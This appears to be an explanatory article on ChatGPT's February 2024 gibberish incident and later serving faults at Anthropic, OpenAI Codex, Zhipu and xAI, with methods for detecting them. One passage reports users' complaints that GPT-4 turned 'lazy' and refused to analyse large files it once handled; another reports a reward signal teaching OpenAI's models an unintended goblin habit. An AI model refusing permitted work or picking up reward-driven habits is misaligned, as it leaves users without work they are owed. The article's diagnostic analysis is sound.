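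The most popular answer in the poll was a reasonable guess from the symptoms, since Roll and colleagues produced similar ones by damaging the weights of small models. The quick repair is also consistent with that answer, because a company can restore a model's previous weights without retraining.

Bad weights, however, should give bad answers on any type of GPU, even when every kernel works correctly. OpenAI wrote that the kernels were wrong, which rules out both corrupted weights and a badly trained new version as the cause. A new version could still have prompted the change. If OpenAI had introduced one that day with faster kernels to run it, "a new version of GPT-4 Turbo with bugs" would be a fairly accurate description. The company neither announced such a version nor denied that there was one.

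TechTalks also raised the possibility that part of the model had stopped working. Unofficial reports described ChatGPT as a "mixture of experts", a model that contains several specialised networks and uses only some of them at a time. The postmortem doesn't rule this possibility out. Experts, like the rest of a model, run on kernels, and engineers often spread them over several GPUs, so a mistake in combining their results could easily depend on the GPU configuration.

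Other people blamed training data. In *ChatGPT Is Acting Weird and No One Knows Why*, Cawley (2024) quoted James Zou, an AI researcher at Stanford, who said GPT-4 changes rapidly because it receives feedback from millions of users. Zou had spoken to Business Insider, and it is unclear whether he was talking about this incident. A Slashdot commenter blamed "LLM inbreeding", which means training models on text that other models wrote. The Daily Beast reported one user's joke that OpenAI might have already processed Reddit users' posts. Reddit's plan to sell those posts to AI companies had become news a day earlier.

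None of this could affect ChatGPT until OpenAI had trained and deployed new weights. Conversations with users do not alter the weights by themselves. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote on ChatGPT's X account that it had not updated GPT-4 since 11 November, almost four weeks earlier, although people had been using it throughout. The postmortem, if right, also rules out the training theories because bad training data would not explain why the errors depended on the GPU configuration.

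### Confusion between tokens

Some readers suspected that the system had mixed up its tokens. One Slashdot commenter compared the fault to columns shifting in a spreadsheet. Another agreed and compared it to typing with misplaced fingers on a keyboard that had 400,000 keys, each for a different word.

The second commenter had tried to decode an answer about whether a dog could eat Cheerios cereal. The commenter read "checking with your vet for postured over-distance" as advice to ask a vet for a scientifically educated opinion. Some of the translation is generous, such as reading "kind-leek, cosmo cavalcade" as an advertisement for dog treats.

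Still, the gist partly survived, which counts against the spreadsheet comparison. A shift would replace "vet" with an unrelated piece of text. Slightly wrong scores, or an occasional missed token, explain the recognisable meaning much better.

OpenAI encouraged theories of this kind by comparing the fault to being "lost in translation". The postmortem does not strictly refute them. The long correct openings rule out a general shift, but not occasional mistakes in picking a token.

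### The "lazier" GPT-4 of late 2023

In late 2023, users had complained that GPT-4 was getting lazy. Popular Science describes people who found that ChatGPT now refused to analyse large files, though it had done so months before. In its December post, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and wrote that the change was not intentional. One user who replied wondered whether language models got seasonal depression from imitating people in winter, and another had got complete answers by telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers".

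Popular Science and Griffin both mentioned these complaints in their articles on the February gibberish, but neither claimed that the problems had the same cause. Griffin wrote that it was not the first time ChatGPT had changed how it answered "seemingly without developer OpenAI's input". OpenAI, however, blamed the February gibberish on its own optimization.

TechRadar called the gibberish a "wholly different issue" from the earlier complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy, and the evidence supports this. Those complaints were about readable answers that provided too little, over a period of weeks. The February output appeared suddenly, was far too long and much of it unreadable, and returned to normal within about a day. OpenAI dated the faulty optimization to 20 February 2024, so that bug cannot have caused complaints from the previous year. Some other serving fault might have contributed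 to the laziness, but the February postmortem is no evidence for or against that.

### Hackers, hoaxes and a chatbot gone rogue

Some respondents to Marcus's poll thought hackers had attacked OpenAI, and others blamed hardware. The hardware guess was partly right because the fault depended on the GPUs, but OpenAI blamed the kernels, which are software and can give wrong results on healthy chips.

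The postmortem contradicts the hacking theory, because OpenAI traced the bug to its own change. The refutation depends heavily on OpenAI's honesty, since a company might want to hide an intrusion. But nobody produced evidence of an attack, and failed optimizations are much more common than attacks.

Jeffrey found people who thought the episode was an elaborate hoax and that OpenAI had taken part. The postmortem cannot rule this out, because it would be part of the hoax. But if the theory were true, many unconnected people, including the forum user who had asked about curtains, would have to have invented long answers in a similar style. Jeffrey's own guess, a misplaced comma, was among the better ones because OpenAI described roughly that, a small mistake in code.

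The more dramatic theories were about the chatbot's mind. Thalen reported that many users suggested it had "gone rogue". Jeffrey found some who thought ChatGPT was struggling with words as it became sentient, and one who wrote that it was "breaking into singularity", the point at which AI escapes human control. How many meant this seriously is hard to know. VentureBeat described talk of a robot uprising as joking, and a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database includes a post by Alex Hanna, who was pleased that few people had reacted as if a "supermind" had gone out of control.

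OpenAI's explanation accounts for the incoherent output without any change in the chatbot's aims, and a fault that depends on the arrangement of GPUs is weak evidence of a new intention. It is also unclear why becoming aware, or turning against its users, would make a chatbot write worse sentences. One Slashdot commenter asked what test could show that ChatGPT has no mind. The postmortem, which describes faulty kernels, doesn't provide such a test or settle whether language models can be conscious.

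The table lists the main theories. All the verdicts assume that OpenAI's account is accurate and complete.

| Theory | Reported by | What one would expect to see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature set too high | ITPro, Ars Technica | Strange words on every type of GPU | Refuted as a setting; a similar effect fits |
| Lost conversation context | Ars Technica | Failures mainly in long chats | Overflow refuted; a kernel misreading the cache is open |
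| New GPT-4 Turbo version | Ars Technica | Failures wherever the new version ran | Refuted as the cause; open as the occasion |
| Memory feature | Ars Technica | Wrong personal details in normal prose | Refuted as the cause; open as the occasion |
| Corrupted weights | Entrepreneur | Bad answers even with correct kernels | Refuted |
| Failed "experts" | TechTalks | Errors that vary with the text | Open |
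| Training on AI-written text | Slashdot | Worse answers after retraining | Refuted |
| Confusion between tokens | Slashdot | Unrelated words in place of correct ones | General shift unlikely; occasional wrong picks open |
| Continued "laziness" | Popular Science, Griffin | Short answers and refusals | Refuted |
| Hacking | Entrepreneur | Signs of an intrusion | Refuted |
| Rogue or aware chatbot | Thalen, Jeffrey | Nothing specific | Refuted as the cause of the gibberish |

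### The claim that OpenAI could not diagnose the fault

The news site Cointelegraph wrote that OpenAI might be unable to diagnose the problem. There was some basis for this. TechTalks called large language models "big black boxes" and said their behaviour can change dramatically after retraining. In December, OpenAI responded to the laziness complaints by writing that "model behavior can be unpredictable" and that it was looking into a fix. DailyAI thought OpenAI had not seemed to know why GPT-4's quality shifted during 2023.

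A kernel is much easier to diagnose than a model because engineers know what result it should give. In the butter example, if a new kernel gives "roof" a much higher logit than the old one did, engineers can tell that something is wrong without knowing how the model learned that "roof" is an unlikely word there.

If OpenAI's published explanation is correct, Cointelegraph's doubt was misplaced. Even if it is wrong, OpenAI did stop the gibberish, which would have been difficult without at least finding the change responsible.

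However, finding a software bug does not explain the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't explain why one conversation turned into mock Shakespeare and another into Spanglish, or why the tomato recipe was coherent again by the time it recommended clean hands. The answers depend partly on what the model had learned, and OpenAI could repair the kernels without knowing those answers. Cointelegraph could more safely have doubted that OpenAI could explain each strange output.

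### Marcus's warning

Marcus declined to guess the cause but considered the episode a wake-up call. He described generative AI as "a kind of alchemy" in which companies collect as much data as they can, tinker with hidden instructions and hope for the best. He argued that these systems had never been stable, that nobody had been able to engineer safety guarantees for them, and that the world needed "altogether different technologies" that would be easier to interpret and debug.

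OpenAI's bug was in the code that runs the model, which engineers write and test like other software. The faulty kernels would have spoiled the output of even a model that everyone understood perfectly, so the episode is weak evidence that companies should replace language models with something else. The writer of a post embedded in VentureBeat's article wanted "far more interpretability" before anyone used such models where safety was critical, but comparing the kernels' results directly would be a better way to catch this kind of error.

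Marcus's argument about maintenance is stronger. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes how operators of an ordinary service can send it a simple request and check for the expected response, or release a new version gradually while watching their graphs for sudden changes. The article argues that these methods are hard to reuse for machine learning. For instance, a count of failed requests would not have revealed ChatGPT's gibberish.

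Software that uses ChatGPT as one step in a longer process may not detect gibberish that a human reader would notice. TechTalks warned that such an application would pass the bad text to its other parts without raising an alarm. Marcus had similar worries about uses in defence and medicine. Faults with similar visible effects have continued. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about ten and a half hours in August 2026 when some requests to an OpenAI model returned incomplete, malformed or unexpected answers, though the cause may have been quite different.

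Marcus also wanted OpenAI to explain what had happened. In *The last two weeks at OpenAI*, apparently published after the postmortem, he called the episode "mostly unexplained". That is harsh but defensible, because OpenAI named a type of fault without identifying the mistake, the model or the GPUs. "Opaque" can mean either that a company keeps its methods secret or that nobody fully understands how a model works. A longer postmortem would have reduced the secrecy without helping anyone understand the model.

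### Luccioni's case for open models

Ars Technica quoted a post by Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models. Luccioni wrote that closed services can break when the provider updates one of their components, and that tools built on them then break too. Luccioni argued that open-source models have the advantage of "allowing you to pinpoint and fix the problem!"

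The part about updates is strong, because a business that runs an open model on its own machines can decide when to change the weights, kernels or GPUs, which ChatGPT's users could not do on 20 February. The business can also test a new kernel on a copy of the system first and keep the old one if the answers get worse.

An open model also makes it easier to find where an error starts. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* points out that companies with closed models often hide the probabilities of possible next tokens, which developers can read directly from open models. These probabilities would have been useful in February 2024. In the butter example, if "roof" appeared too often and its probability had risen from 0.006 to 0.236, the scores were probably at fault. If its probability was still 0.006, the error probably came later, in the draw.

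But access to the weights alone would not have revealed the bug. If outsiders had run GPT-4's weights with correct kernels, the model would have worked normally, which would have been good evidence that the weights were sound. Luccioni's argument is strongest when the inference engine is open as well.

Liu and colleagues found many bugs in open engines too. Anyone with the skill can inspect the code and propose a fix, but many businesses employ no one who can, and some of them would probably have taken much longer than OpenAI to find a faulty kernel.

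Users of closed models can also monitor them for changes. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes two methods that send very short prompts and request only one token at a time. The more sensitive one, Logprob Tracking, needs an API that returns token log probabilities, while Black-Box Border Input Tracking works without them. A business using either method might notice that a model had changed and stop relying on it for the day, but it would still have to wait for the provider to find the bug.

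## Similar faults documented since 2024 and how they were found

Several AI companies have since described faults in the software that runs their models, some in much more detail than OpenAI gave in February 2024. One case at Anthropic is similar enough to make OpenAI's account more credible. Most of the later faults took weeks to diagnose, while OpenAI found the cause of its own within about a day.

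### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse. The company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three separate faults, which it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so the same weights run through different code depending on which kind handles a request.

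The first fault began on 5 August and affected Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and its software sent some ordinary requests there by mistake. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, which accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers.

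The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others had no trouble.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. A person who asked a question in English might see the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. Other answers contained Chinese characters or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August. It affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

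### How Claude lost its most likely token

The third fault was in the code that selects tokens. Claude uses top-p, typically set to 0.99 or 0.999, so the software has to sort the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Sorting them is complicated because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more.

In December 2024, engineers discovered that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was 0, the setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

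By August 2025, they thought they had found the reason. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit BF16 format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely. As a simplified example, suppose one operation calculates the highest probability in the butter sentence as 0.837, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation uses BF16, it rounds the probability of "toast" to 0.836 and removes it, even though "toast" is the most likely token.

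Anthropic deployed new sampling code on 25 or 26 August (its postmortem gives both dates). The code fixed the mismatch, so the old workaround seemed unnecessary and the engineers removed it. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a method called approximate top-k.

Approximate top-k finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely ones, where errors should not affect quality. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and leave out the most likely token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it could also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

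The bug was hard to study because it depended on things that should have been irrelevant, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers eventually produced a short piece of code that triggered the bug on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs). Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which was no longer as slow as it had been, and moved some other operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

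Anthropic's bug is the best evidence from another company that OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Anthropic changed the code that chooses tokens, and in some configurations it then returned wrong results, although the model's weights were the same. OpenAI had described much the same thing eighteen months earlier. The two companies may still have had different bugs, since Anthropic's was in a compiler for Google's chips and OpenAI blamed kernels running on GPUs. Anthropic also did not report whole answers as incoherent as ChatGPT's answer about curtains.

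### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and deployed the change to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so its answer still passes a benchmark scored only on the final result.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about.

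The faults overlapped, and each had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how the diagnosis developed. On 9 September (UTC), Anthropic listed two faults as resolved but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault, and ten minutes later announced it had identified the root causes. It published the postmortem on 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault began.

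Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This would probably catch another misplaced Thai greeting, but it would have missed most of the curtain answer, where nearly all the wrong words were English. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. The continuous checks matter most for routing faults, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would not detect them. Anthropic also planned better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy.

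### Later faults in Codex, Claude Code, GLM-5 and Grok

OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its programming assistant, in autumn 2025. Complaints about its quality increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. OpenAI's own usage and main product figures did not show an obvious problem, but it assigned a team to investigate full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on 31 October that the team had found several smaller causes rather than one large one, along with changes in how people used Codex.

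One of the smaller causes was a bug in Codex's constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required structure. The bug led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers changed language partway through. In one example, an English explanation of a computer program ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The case is useful for judging the Spanglish answers of 2024 because OpenAI traced a change of language to faulty sampling code.

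The team also tested each type of hardware and noticed slight performance problems on some older machines. A statistical analysis of user retention gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The engineers then compared the token numbers sent to the inference engine across months of software versions and found two extra newline characters, which turned out to be harmless.

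Even this investigation missed a fault in the part of Codex that runs on users' own computers. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes the fault. OpenAI had released the faulty code on 1 October, while users were already complaining, and johnzfitch reported the cause more than three months later, on 8 January 2026.

Claude Code users again complained for weeks in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes were responsible, each affecting different users at different times. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, lowering the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to reduce delays. Its internal tests had found only slightly worse results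 on most tasks, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change contained a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic writes that this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The third change restricted the model through its prompt.

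Anthropic fixed the last of these problems on 20 April. It wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that it was immediately able to rule out its API and inference software. The diagnosis was still not quick, because product software between the user and the model also decides what text the model receives.

The later case most like ChatGPT's gibberish involved GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In spring 2026, users who gave it complex programming tasks reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters. According to a news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers investigated for weeks. They could not reproduce the problem on a normal test system, which suggested that the weights were sound. When they imitated the live system and increased its load, three to five requests in every 10,000 went wrong.

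The main cause was a conflict in the key–value cache. Zhipu used one set of machines to process each prompt and another to generate the answer. If a request ended early, the second set could give its memory to a new request while the first set was still writing to it. The new request could then read the old request's data. A second bug let the model read parts of the cache before they had finished loading. Zhipu fixed both by making the machines wait for each other.

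Zhipu also found a way to detect when GLM-5's serving fault was causing incoherent text or loops. Its system used speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. When the cache was wrong, the text was garbled and the main model rejected nearly all the guesses. It accepted almost all of them when the text was stuck in a loop, because repeated text is easy to guess. Zhipu therefore programmed the system to stop an answer if the acceptance figures became unusually low or high.

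Less is known about xAI's chatbot Grok, which gave users nonsensical answers in August 2026. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that most of the trouble was on a web version called Grok Lite, and describes it as a temporary bug that xAI had acknowledged and resolved. Gizmodo's *Grok is having a hard time* quotes the official Grok account, which called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch". That account posts the chatbot's own answers, so the phrase is no better evidence than ChatGPT's apologies for its Spanglish. It also names no cause, and is considerably less informative than OpenAI's seven-sentence explanation in 2024.

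### Goblins that came from training

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins more often, usually in metaphors. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The answers still made sense and a single mention was harmless, but the habit became more obvious with later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to training. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose at the time, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy answers therefore used the word nearly 80 times as often as other answers.

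The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI examined answers its models had written during reinforcement learning, training in which a model receives numerical rewards for good answers. It compared answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned them.

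This did not explain why goblins also appeared when the Nerdy personality was off. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training with the personality on and off, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread beyond the condition in which the model was rewarded for it. Some of the model's own answers then became training examples, which could strengthen the habit. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

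OpenAI did not report running the weights on different GPUs, but it had little need to, because other evidence already pointed away from a serving fault. A faulty kernel might produce strange words on some machines, but I see no obvious way it could produce mentions of goblins mainly for people who had chosen one personality. Nor would it explain why a reward system gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. These mentions also increased over several generations of models, while a serving fault usually starts when somebody changes the software or hardware.

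The repair also differed from that of February 2024, when restoring the old software would have been enough to fix the kernel fault. This time OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause and still had the habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

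### How to separate a serving fault from a trained behaviour

The quickest test is to reverse the latest software change while keeping the same weights. If the answers improve, the change was probably responsible, and reversing it has also fixed the system. Engineers can be more certain if the fault returns when they restore the change on a test machine. The test works badly when several faults overlap, as they did at Anthropic, because complaints continue after the first fix. It also fails if a company releases new weights and new software together and then reverses both.

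Another test is to run the same weights on different hardware. If the problem appears only on some GPUs, the weights are unlikely to be the cause. Normal output on one test machine is less conclusive, since Zhipu's fault appeared only under heavy load.

Engineers can also compare the model's numbers with those from a trusted copy. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running compressed models on ordinary processors, recommends giving the same prompt to both systems and comparing their logits and some results from earlier layers. Rounding can make the numbers differ slightly, so engineers must decide beforehand how much difference to allow. A large difference can reveal mistakes in splitting the text into tokens, encoding word order or compressing the weights. If, for example, both systems give "goblin" an unusually high probability, the cause is probably in the weights or the prompt, but if only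 the live system does, the serving software is the more likely cause.

Comparing logits does not reveal a mistake in the random draw that follows, but the engineers can check for one by replaying the answer with the same random numbers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed such a test for systems that sample by adding random noise to the logits. The checker uses the same random seed as the original system, so it adds the same noise.

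In the earlier butter example, the correct choice was "bread", with a total of 5.97 against 5.37 for "toast". Suppose the live system wrote "pan" instead, and the noise for "pan" was 0.5. Its total should have been 2.5, which is 3.47 below that of "bread". Ordinary rounding would not cause such a large gap. If the live system had written "toast", the gap would have been 0.6, which is still suspicious but less so. The test averages these gaps over many tokens.

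The checker can process the whole finished answer at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. This also prevents one small difference from making the rest of the replay diverge, a serious problem for simpler tests that just repeat a question. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different answers. Thinking Machines showed that special kernels can remove most of this variation, but only if the model, software and type of hardware stay the same.

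Karvonen and colleagues tried their test on three open models with between 8 billion and 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. In the correct setups, more than 98% of tokens matched the replay exactly. The researchers then introduced faults, including storing each weight in four bits, which providers sometimes do to save money. The test detected the four-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a third of the length of the curtain answer. Detecting a less precisely stored key–value cache was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

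A second method from the same paper compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations, and needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit weights. But it checks only the calculations that lead to the logits, so it would miss a fault in the random selection of a token. OpenAI could have used both methods to narrow down where its kernels went wrong.

Outsiders can use replay tests when a provider runs an open model, because they can obtain the same weights. Such tests are needed because a provider's version may not match the original. Karvonen and colleagues report that, in a rough comparison of how the open model Kimi K2 used software tools, some providers' versions reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version. Outsiders cannot run replay tests on a closed model such as GPT-4, because only OpenAI has the trusted copy.

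In principle, a provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that it had run the promised calculation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token to create such a proof for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a proof for the curtain answer would take about four weeks. Newer methods need less computation because they check only samples of the work. However, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that proving which calculation ran does not establish that its results are good. If OpenAI had registered the faulty kernels as the correct software, a valid proof would have confirmed only that ChatGPT was running them.

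### Why mild faults take longer to find

The table compares the cases. The times are approximate and do not all start from the same point, because some companies published the time a fault began and others published only the time people complained.

| Case | Cause | Share affected | Time to diagnosis or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Kernels wrong in certain GPU configurations | No figure | Explained about 25 hours after the first notice |
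| Claude, wrong servers | Routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days from start to first fix |
| Claude, wrong characters | TPU misconfiguration | A "small subset" of users | 8 days from start to repair |
| Claude, lost tokens | Compiler bug in approximate top-k | No figure | 9–10 days for Haiku 3.5, 17–18 for Opus 3 |
| Codex, changes of language | Constrained sampling bug | Under 0.25% of sessions | Up to six and a half weeks after complaints rose |
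| Claude Code, 2026 | Three product changes | Different for each change | Nearly seven weeks from first change to last fix |
| GLM-5 | Cache conflicts under load | 3–5 in 10,000 requests in a test | Weeks |
| Grok, August 2026 | Not published | No figure | Not published |
| Goblins | Reward for a "Nerdy" style | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of answers | About four months |

OpenAI resolved the February 2024 fault much faster than it or other companies resolved the other explained faults, probably mainly because the fault was so severe. Users could recognise the gibberish without a benchmark and complained the same day, so engineers had only a few recent changes to check. Of Anthropic's three faults, the one that produced Thai and Chinese characters was the easiest for users to recognise, and the company repaired it sooner than the other two.

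OpenAI's speed may also be less exceptional than it appears in the table. Companies are more likely to write long reports about faults that annoyed customers for weeks. A bug they find and reverse within an hour may get two lines on a status page or no mention at all.

Mild faults are hard to see in average scores. Suppose Anthropic's routing error had reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points (an invented figure) on the requests it affected. When it affected 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.16 points. Most benchmarks are too noisy to detect such a small drop, and most users would have had no reason to complain.

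Better statistics can help. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing the old and new software question by question. For example, the old software might answer half of 10,000 test questions correctly. With the new software, 540 answers change from right to wrong and 460 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. If engineers treat the two scores as unrelated, they will calculate that a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 13% of the time, and they might well ignore the drop.

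But both versions answered the same questions, so only the 1,000 changed answers matter. If the new software were just as good, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of getting at least 540 heads in 1,000 coin tosses is only about 0.6%, so this result is a much stronger reason to investigate. This method let Kübler and colleagues confidently detect drops as small as 0.3%. They also suggest leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, which cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions.

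Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that is a fairly good model of a milder version of the ChatGPT bug. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the probabilities and picked at random from the most likely candidates. Some choices would have been visibly strange when it picked from the top 32, but most answers would have looked normal when it picked from only the top two. With the largest of the three models they tested, their standard test could not reliably distinguish the top-two version from harmless differences between GPUs. The test became reliable when the checking machine had the same type and arrangement of GPUs as the machine that generated the answer, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large errors.
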